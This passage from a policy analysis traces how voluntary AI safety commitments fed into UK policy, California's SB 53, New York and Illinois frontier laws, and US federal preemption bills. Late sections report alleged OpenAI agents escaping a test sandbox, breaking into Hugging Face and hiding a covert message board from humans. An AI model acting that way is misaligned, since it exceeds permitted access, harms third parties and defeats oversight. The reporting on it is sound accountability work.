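Kyle also told lawmakers that the law would not make the conditions on safety testing stricter, as Hersey (2024) reported in *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*. That probably reassured the companies, but it weakened the case for passing the law quickly. As in the economists' model, if the code was working and the law would require nothing more, the law's supporters had little to gain from it except certainty that the companies would keep cooperating. Ministers could easily put the law off for as long as the companies cooperated.

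The *Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the UK's AI bill because they wanted to align with the new Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, while ministers planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Neither reason has much to do with the voluntary commitments. The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the next session's bills, did not include an AI bill.

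### Britain in late 2026

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in the summer of 2026 and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat in the cabinet. Narayan said at a Labour conference event that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, thought the copyright claim overstated the law. A developer can train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that copies without permission mainly risks a civil claim from the owners. Narayan's argument also does not cover models that companies train abroad and sell in Britain.

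Two weeks later Narayan was more open to a law. "We will legislate wherever necessary," he said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). He compared the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) to the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws protecting child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. On AI, by contrast, Britain has more than a hundred technical experts at the institute but no frontier AI law for them to enforce.

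The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) explained in November what that means in practice. The institute's work has depended on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee three things:

- access to new models before their release
- disclosure of incidents
- action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe

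The committee listed ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of any power to halt a model's deployment, and recommended legislation to help close them.

By then the government had taken one step towards legal powers. In October, according to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, part of what companies agreed to at Bletchley could become compulsory through a cyber security law. The voluntary commitments would then have been a partial bridge to regulation, though three years late.

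Pressure for a fuller law rose after a cyberattack, probably using AI tools, hit the Department for Work and Pensions. Burnham warned MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and promised to seek safeguards before he hosts the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027 (Barker, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, 2026). He proposed four principles, including human control and independent verification, but did not commit to new laws (Khan, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, 2026). The government now gives priority to an international agreement, with a dedicated British law to follow (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, 2026).

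Reynolds has a point, since most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, and no British law can stop a company from training a model in California. But a country can set conditions for selling a model to its own citizens, as the EU does. The government itself assumes in its cyber bill clause that British law can apply to foreign developers.

### A named bill and an unnamed one

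Officials in both countries clearly intended their voluntary measures to lead to regulation, but neither country has turned them into a frontier AI law, and the two efforts failed in different ways. So far, neither case supports the view that voluntary commitments were a bridge to regulation.

Canada's experience supports the view that the voluntary code was a stopgap. The bill came before the code and ran into trouble for other reasons, and the code seems to have made little difference to its chances of passing. Trudeau also led a minority government, which could not pass a contested bill without votes from another party.

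The British case is harder to classify. Unlike Biden, who faced a divided Congress, Labour had the votes to pass a bill at any time after July 2024. A law therefore had a real chance, which the substitute reading requires. Ministers also praised the voluntary agreements while the bill was slipping. But there is no evidence that the agreements caused the delay, and the reported reasons for it involve Washington and copyright. The agreements most likely made delay easier for ministers to accept, because the institute was getting access to models without a law. That gives the substitute reading some support, though a minister's statement that the promises had made the bill unnecessary would have been stronger evidence.

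Canada's code named the bill that was meant to follow it. The bill still died, on 6 January 2025, but because it had been named, anyone could see that it had failed and ask the next government what would replace it. Britain's bill never had a text, so it never formally failed, and successive ministers could keep promising it.

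## California, New York and Illinois: safety frameworks written into law

Unlike Canada and Britain, three American states have passed laws on frontier models. California's took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, which the Seoul signatories had promised to do voluntarily. California passed its law after its governor vetoed an earlier, stricter bill.

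### The bill Newsom vetoed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required yearly outside audits and reports of safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours.

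Google, Meta and OpenAI had all signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, and all three opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the federal government should set the rules for frontier AI, to avoid a patchwork of state laws. Wiener replied that Congress had not acted and probably would not, and that the bill would require large AI companies to test their models for catastrophic risks, which they had already committed to doing. Venkatasubramanian had made the same feasibility argument in 2023. The three companies still opposed the bill, but Anthropic wrote, after amendments, that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

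The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this "could give the public a false sense of security", as quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, and he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

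Newsom did not cite the companies' promises as a reason for the veto. He did mention voluntary guidance on national security risks that the US AI Safety Institute was developing. This slightly supports the substitute reading, because a governor rejecting a binding law pointed to non-binding federal work on the same risks, but the guidance was a minor part of his case. Kwon argued for federal rules instead of state ones, which is also different from arguing for promises instead of rules. Less than four months after the veto, Trump revoked the order that had given the institute much of its work.

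### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed Wiener's second bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first, SB 1047. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as the stricter version of the new law.

The law (text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. Newsom had objected to a law aimed at the biggest models, yet he signed one with the same computing threshold. The duties imposed on companies had changed much more.

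The law addresses "catastrophic risk", meaning that a model could foreseeably contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping its developer's or user's control. The definition does not cover bias or discrimination.

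A large developer must write, publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects. Among them are:

- the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result
- its review of those safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- its use of outside assessors
- the security of unreleased model weights
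- its response to serious incidents
- the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets round human oversight

It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report covers basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must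 describe the kind of material they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The public can't obtain these reports under the state's records law. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

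California's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. An employer may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general or a federal authority that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. If a covered employee shows that a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

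A large developer that breaks the rules on frameworks, reports or incidents faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could be fined up to 3% of its turnover. SB 53's penalty section does not cover smaller frontier developers, so they must report incidents but face no fine under the law if they fail to.

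### How a company's own promise becomes a legal duty

SB 53 contains no test that a model has to pass. Instead, it makes the company's own policy enforceable, in four steps:

1. The company must have a framework covering the ten subjects, so it can't avoid the law by promising nothing at all.
2. It must publish the framework, which fixes the promise in words that anyone can check.
3. It must follow the framework, and a departure from it is a violation even if nobody comes to harm.
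4. It must report on each new model and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, so outsiders have some evidence with which to compare the promise.

The third step changed the most. Biden's order required only honest disclosure, but in California, a large company that promises good security in its framework and then neglects it has broken the law, even if it openly admits this.

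Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue promises in its framework that outside specialists will test whether every major new model could help with biological weapons before it is released. The specialists need four weeks, but a competitor is about to launch a similar model, so the company skips the test and releases its own.

In 2024 the company would have broken a public promise, and perhaps its Seoul commitment, but would not have had to tell anyone. If the breach became known, a consumer protection agency could have tried to prove that the published policy deceived the public, which is hard to do when few customers have read it.

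In California in 2026, skipping the test is itself a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. The company must also state in its transparency report how far outside evaluators took part. The attorney general can read any admission that they did not, and falsely claiming that they did is a second violation, with another penalty of up to $1 million. A member of the safety team who knows the truth can report it to the attorney general with legal protection.

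The fine alone would not have stopped this company. If releasing the model four weeks early brings in an extra $5 million a week, the company gains $20 million and risks a $2 million fine. The law therefore depends heavily on companies' dislike of publicity and lawsuits, as voluntary promises did. But it gives critics more to publicize and adds a formal finding that the company broke the law.

A more cautious company could avoid even that by changing its framework before the release, for example to promise outside testing "where time allows". It would have 30 days to publish the change and justify it, but SB 53 does not require the justification to be a good one. The company could then release the untested model without departing from its framework. According to an analysis of the bill for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures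 and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

The company therefore still writes most of the standard. The attorney general can act if a framework is missing, incomplete or ignored, but SB 53 gives no official the power to reject one for being too lax. In the EU, the AI Office can at least question a company's risk levels. A company with a vague framework also has less to fear from the law than one with a precise framework, so sceptics could reasonably expect frameworks to become less specific now that breaking them carries a penalty. But the law requires companies to explain any material change publicly, so a retreat would be visible.

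### Which promises the law came from

California provides the best evidence so far that voluntary promises helped to produce a binding rule. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature declared that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" writing and publishing safety frameworks as an industry best practice. It also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough, so mandatory reporting was necessary.

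In this finding, the spread of voluntary frameworks is evidence that companies could write them, and their unevenness is evidence that promises were not enough. A legislature that saw voluntary commitments as a substitute for regulation would have taken the same facts as a reason to leave the companies alone. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes SB 53 as an attempt to convert "years of voluntary corporate commitments" into enforceable public accountability.

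Wiener, the bills' author, had drawn the same connection before. He replied to OpenAI that SB 1047 matched the companies' existing commitments. After the veto, he called those commitments admirable but unenforceable, and said that such promises rarely work out well for the public.

Another source was a group of experts whom Newsom asked for advice when he vetoed SB 1047. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, reports of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers over detailed rules on how to build models. The legislature cited the group twice in its findings, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that the law adopts key elements of the report.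 The companies' promises were therefore one influence among several. Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, also sponsored the bill, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before Newsom signed it. It argued that the bill would formalise what it and several competitors already did, and that without a legal requirement companies might cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. The endorsement fits the explanation that some careful companies want rules to bind their rivals. It was also an easy position to take, because the law adds little to the costs of a company that already publishes a framework.

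None of this establishes a link with the White House deal in particular. SB 53 mentions neither the White House nor Seoul, so the comparison has to rest on content:

- **From Seoul and the companies' own policies:** the framework itself, its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards tied to those thresholds, and the internal governance to carry it all out. The July 2023 text had no equivalent.
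- **From the White House list, or from practices it recorded:** protection of "unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders, and a public report on each new model. The Seoul text repeated both promises, so California's drafters could have found them there. Some companies were also publishing system cards before July 2023.
- **From neither:** the protection of whistleblowers, the 15-day deadline for incidents, the ban on misleading statements, and the penalties. The White House promise to share information with governments was at most a distant ancestor of incident reporting.

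SB 53 does not require developers to fulfill the White House commitments on bounties for reporting flaws, research on societal risks, or public benefit. A separate California law covers the marking of AI-generated media.

The strictest promise companies made in Seoul was not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed their own thresholds. SB 53 enforces this promise only against companies that have copied it into their frameworks.

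One part of SB 53, its definition of a frontier model, does come from Washington. It repeats the computing threshold in Biden's revoked executive order nearly word for word, including the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". The White House commitments had no such threshold. Trump ended the order's reporting duties, but state law still uses its method for deciding which models to cover.

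California would probably have legislated even if the companies had promised nothing, since its legislature was willing to pass the much stricter SB 1047. But it needed a bill the governor would accept. Wiener told KQED that he had worked with Newsom to produce a law that was "meaningful and impactful, and that he would sign", and KQED reported that Newsom signed only after industry resistance had softened the bill. The companies' frameworks were a convenient basis for that compromise, because a duty to follow one's own policy is harder to call unworkable. If this is right, the promises were a bridge to a law but also helped to keep it mild.

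### New York and Illinois follow California

New York began with a more demanding bill. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 1047 contained a similar prohibition. The New York bill covered models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

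Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's AI safety and transparency bill on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from the technology industry and the sponsors' wish for stronger guardrails. The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, replaced much of the original text with text from California's law.

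The amendments also added a revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that computing had previously determined who counted as a large developer, and that the new test narrows the group. The maximum fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. MultiState adds that the final law omits the whistleblower protection and outside audits included in earlier drafts.

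New York still goes further than California in two ways. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. It also gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, broad powers to write and enforce rules. According to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*, a new office in the department will administer the law, funded partly by fees on large developers. California's law leaves the content of a framework almost entirely to the company. New York's department could narrow that freedom over time, if it chooses to and if its powers prove to extend that far.

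The Illinois House passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds the three states' laws very similar in scope and substance. The prominent exception is that Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An audit requirement was among the duties that disappeared in California with the veto of SB 1047.

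| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | Over 10^26 operations | Same test as California | Scope very similar to the other two |
| Large developers | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
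| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

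Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the Illinois penalties, and *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements* gives the state's incident deadline. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the two starting dates.

The Illinois audit closes a gap in California's law. Californian officials might learn about the skipped test only from the company's own report or from an employee. In Illinois, an auditor would check whether the company did what it promised. But the auditor checks only compliance, and a company can comply fully with a weak framework. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement that has caused trouble in financial auditing.

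By the time Illinois acted, state legislators were copying one another's laws more than any voluntary commitment. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* traces much of the Illinois law to SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to Dougherty (2026), the lawmakers behind it estimated that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, and they presented the laws as a national standard built by states. Davis Wright Tremaine agrees that the laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers of frontier models will sell in all three states. The laws cover even a company that declined to sign the White House or Seoul commitments, as long as it is large enough and does business in those states.

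That standard exists partly because Congress has not set another. In his signing statement for SB 53, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom stressed "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". The law does not apply where federal law preempts it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict.

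There is a reasonable case for a law this light. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. The same argument supported voluntary commitments in 2023. The difference is that under SB 53, a company can still revise its framework quickly but cannot quietly ignore it.

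### The first complaints and lawsuits

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively or escaping control. OpenAI replied that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

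As codification is meant to do, SB 53 turned what before 2026 would have been a dispute about whether a company had kept its word into one about whether it had broken the law. The dispute also showed a weakness in letting companies draft the rule, since OpenAI's defence rested on an unclear sentence it had written itself. The Midas Project could not sue under SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek the penalties.

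OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July. KQED reported that OpenAI did not have to tell the state, because SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

The first reason is largely right. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no published estimate puts the damage near $1 billion. But the statute also covers one kind of incident that doesn't require injury, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and so materially increases catastrophic risk. The statute excludes such deception only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure how well its models could hack.

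Some of the agents' reported behaviour might qualify. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) summarises a later court complaint, which describes a covert message board that agents built inside a software tool and cites findings that they did not try to notify humans. It is unclear whether hiding a message board is a "deceptive technique" in the legal sense, but OpenAI arguably had a duty to report.

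That complaint came from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit that sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. LASST sued on its own behalf and did not rely on SB 53. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), it sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices, and the state's computer crime statute. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly caused its agents to enter Hugging Face's systems without permission, after switching off safeguards and giving them tasks they could not solve as intended.

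Two parts of the case are unusual. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show that it was itself injured, and it says its staff lost dozens of hours of other work to briefing regulators and the public. It also relies on a Californian law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defence that their AI caused the harm autonomously. LASST wants court orders against further unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

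The state was already investigating. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal inquiry in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that:

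- OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, with their safeguards removed and without proper oversight
- it missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it
- it misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models securely and under constant watch
- it failed to follow its own internal policies
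- it obstructed the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about

California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state has yet to prove these allegations. OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

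Two of the allegations, the misleading assurances and the broken policies, closely resemble what SB 53 forbids. But Bonta cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law on the front of the complaint. SB 53 could still become part of the case, because the Unfair Competition Law allows claims based on violations of other laws.

Leading with the older statutes has practical advantages. SB 53 punishes false statements about catastrophic risk and departures from a published framework. An assurance about secure testing might not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, and an internal policy might not be part of the framework. The difference in remedies may matter more. SB 53 provides only a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation of its safety and reporting duties, whereas Bonta is asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates.

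## Congress, the missing federal law and the attempt to override the states

Biden and most of the senators who commented on the 2023 commitments expected Congress to follow them with a law, but Congress has passed none on the safety of frontier models. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, and in May 2024 a Senate group led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap that left the details to committees. Since 2025 Congress has argued more about whether to stop the states from writing the promises into law than about doing so itself.

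### The ten-year moratorium

Preemption means that federal law prevails when it conflicts with state law, and that Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject. A preemptive law normally replaces the state rules it removes with a federal rule. The federal rule may be a floor, which states can exceed, or a ceiling, which they can't.

In May 2025 House Republicans added a provision to a large budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The exceptions included laws that made AI easier to deploy and general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. The House passed it by 215 votes to 214.

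Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main supporter in the Senate, wanted to prevent a patchwork of state rules. State legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills that year. A company selling across the country might have had to satisfy dozens of different definitions and deadlines, which is harder for a start-up than for Google. Supporters also feared that this would slow American firms in their competition with Chinese ones. Cruz pointed to the 1998 federal ban on new internet access taxes as a model.

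The patchwork argument was reasonable for subjects such as hiring software, where states were taking different approaches. It was weaker for frontier safety, because no state had such a law in force in mid-2025 and the three that have since passed one largely copied each other.

Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, opposed the moratorium. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that Congress should not stop states from protecting people before passing its own protections, particularly for children and privacy. She briefly agreed with Cruz on a five-year version with more exceptions, then withdrew her support. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill, with only Thom Tillis voting to keep it.

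Opposition to preemption was weaker than the vote suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal after the compromise collapsed. The Senate rejected a ban on state laws that put nothing in their place and was attached to a budget bill Republicans were in a hurry to pass.

If the moratorium had survived, California could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. Until Congress acted, the companies' own promises would have been among the few safeguards specific to frontier models. That would have been very close to the outcome critics feared in 2023, although the moratorium's supporters mainly cited the patchwork of state laws and competition with China, not the promises.

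### Trump's order against state laws

Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and again gave up. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called the measure "controversial" and thought both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

On 11 December 2025 Trump turned to an executive order. It used several kinds of pressure:

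- **Lawsuits:** the attorney general had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- **A list of targets:** the Commerce Department had to identify state laws it considered onerous.
- **Money:** states with such laws could lose access to some remaining federal broadband funds, and agencies had to consider similar conditions on other grants.
- **Federal standards:** the Federal Communications Commission had to consider a reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt state ones.
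- **Legislation:** the president's advisers had to draft a proposal for a national law overriding conflicting state laws.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law. One argument the order names is that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made this argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that applied to farms in other states. Like that law, SB 53 treats in-state and out-of-state businesses the same. The threat to funding also has a weakness, because Congress, not the president, normally decides what conditions come with federal grants.

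The attorney general set up the task force in January 2026. In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, a subject that none of the three state frontier laws covers. No court appears to have blocked any of those three laws. The order also didn't stop New York and Illinois from completing their frontier laws in 2026.

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its own framework. It proposed that states should not regulate AI development, which it described as "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, as Biometric Update reported in *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, and would still control their own use of AI.

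### The June draft: federal duties and a three-year freeze

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* for comment before any formal introduction. The 269-page draft combined preemption with federal safety rules and also covered education, jobs, fraud and research.

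Its frontier provisions closely resemble California's law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework, and every frontier developer above $50 million would have to publish a report with each new model. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident. The maximum penalty would also be $1 million per violation, but each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate violation.

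The draft goes further than California on outside checks. The federal government would license "independent verification organizations" to check whether large developers followed their frameworks and whether those frameworks were good enough. To pass, a company's safeguards would have to be adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. The test is vague, and a verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic. But it would give verifiers grounds to reject a weak framework, whereas California officials can't reject one.

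In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still regulate what happens once a model is on the market. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a document from Trahan's office saying that the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized", and noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing and preempting them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) also found that the draft could displace all three laws.

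If Congress had enacted the draft on 1 January 2027, the bar on state laws would have begun that day, but companies would have had until 1 January 2028 to publish their frameworks. The bar and the federal framework and audit duties would all have expired on 1 January 2030 unless Congress renewed them. The states would have given up three years of enforcement for about two years of mandatory federal frameworks, and neither would have been in force during the first year.

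Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson, head of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the existing floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". A House Democratic commission on AI also found the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

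The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the proposal the best attempt so far at a federal framework for frontier AI but did not want Congress to pass it as written. The institute recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced their next bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with two more sponsors from each party. It develops one part of the June draft, as the Washington Examiner noted in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and leaves out the rest.

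| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Large developers | Over $500 million in revenue in the previous year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow | Publish and follow |
| Federal minimum standards for frameworks | Commerce Department may set them | Commerce Department must set them within 180 days |
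| Outside checks | Licensed verifiers judge compliance and adequacy | Yearly compliance audit; at the very largest developers, licensed verifiers also judge adequacy |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| State laws displaced | Laws specifically regulating model development | Laws on disclosure, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks |
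| Expiry | Framework duties, audits and preemption end after three years | None |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts spending as well as revenue because a company can train a very powerful model before it has many customers. California's revenue test could miss such a company. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to report on them at least every six months. Officials could raise these thresholds and the computing threshold but not lower them, which could be a problem if smaller models become dangerous.

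If a verifier finds a weakness, the company has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about it. The bill does not require the company to accept every recommendation, although the Commerce Department could write rules on when a company must fix a weakness. A verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

The secretary could then stop the model. None of the three state laws contains a power like this, and it would work as follows:

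1. The secretary makes a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The company first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless there is no time.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lasts no more than 45 days.
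3. To continue the restriction, the secretary must issue a final order with written findings. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs new findings.
4. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Defying an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and wilful defiance could bring up to ten years in prison. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. It would therefore give the government a new power but limit improvised action, such as the administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model.

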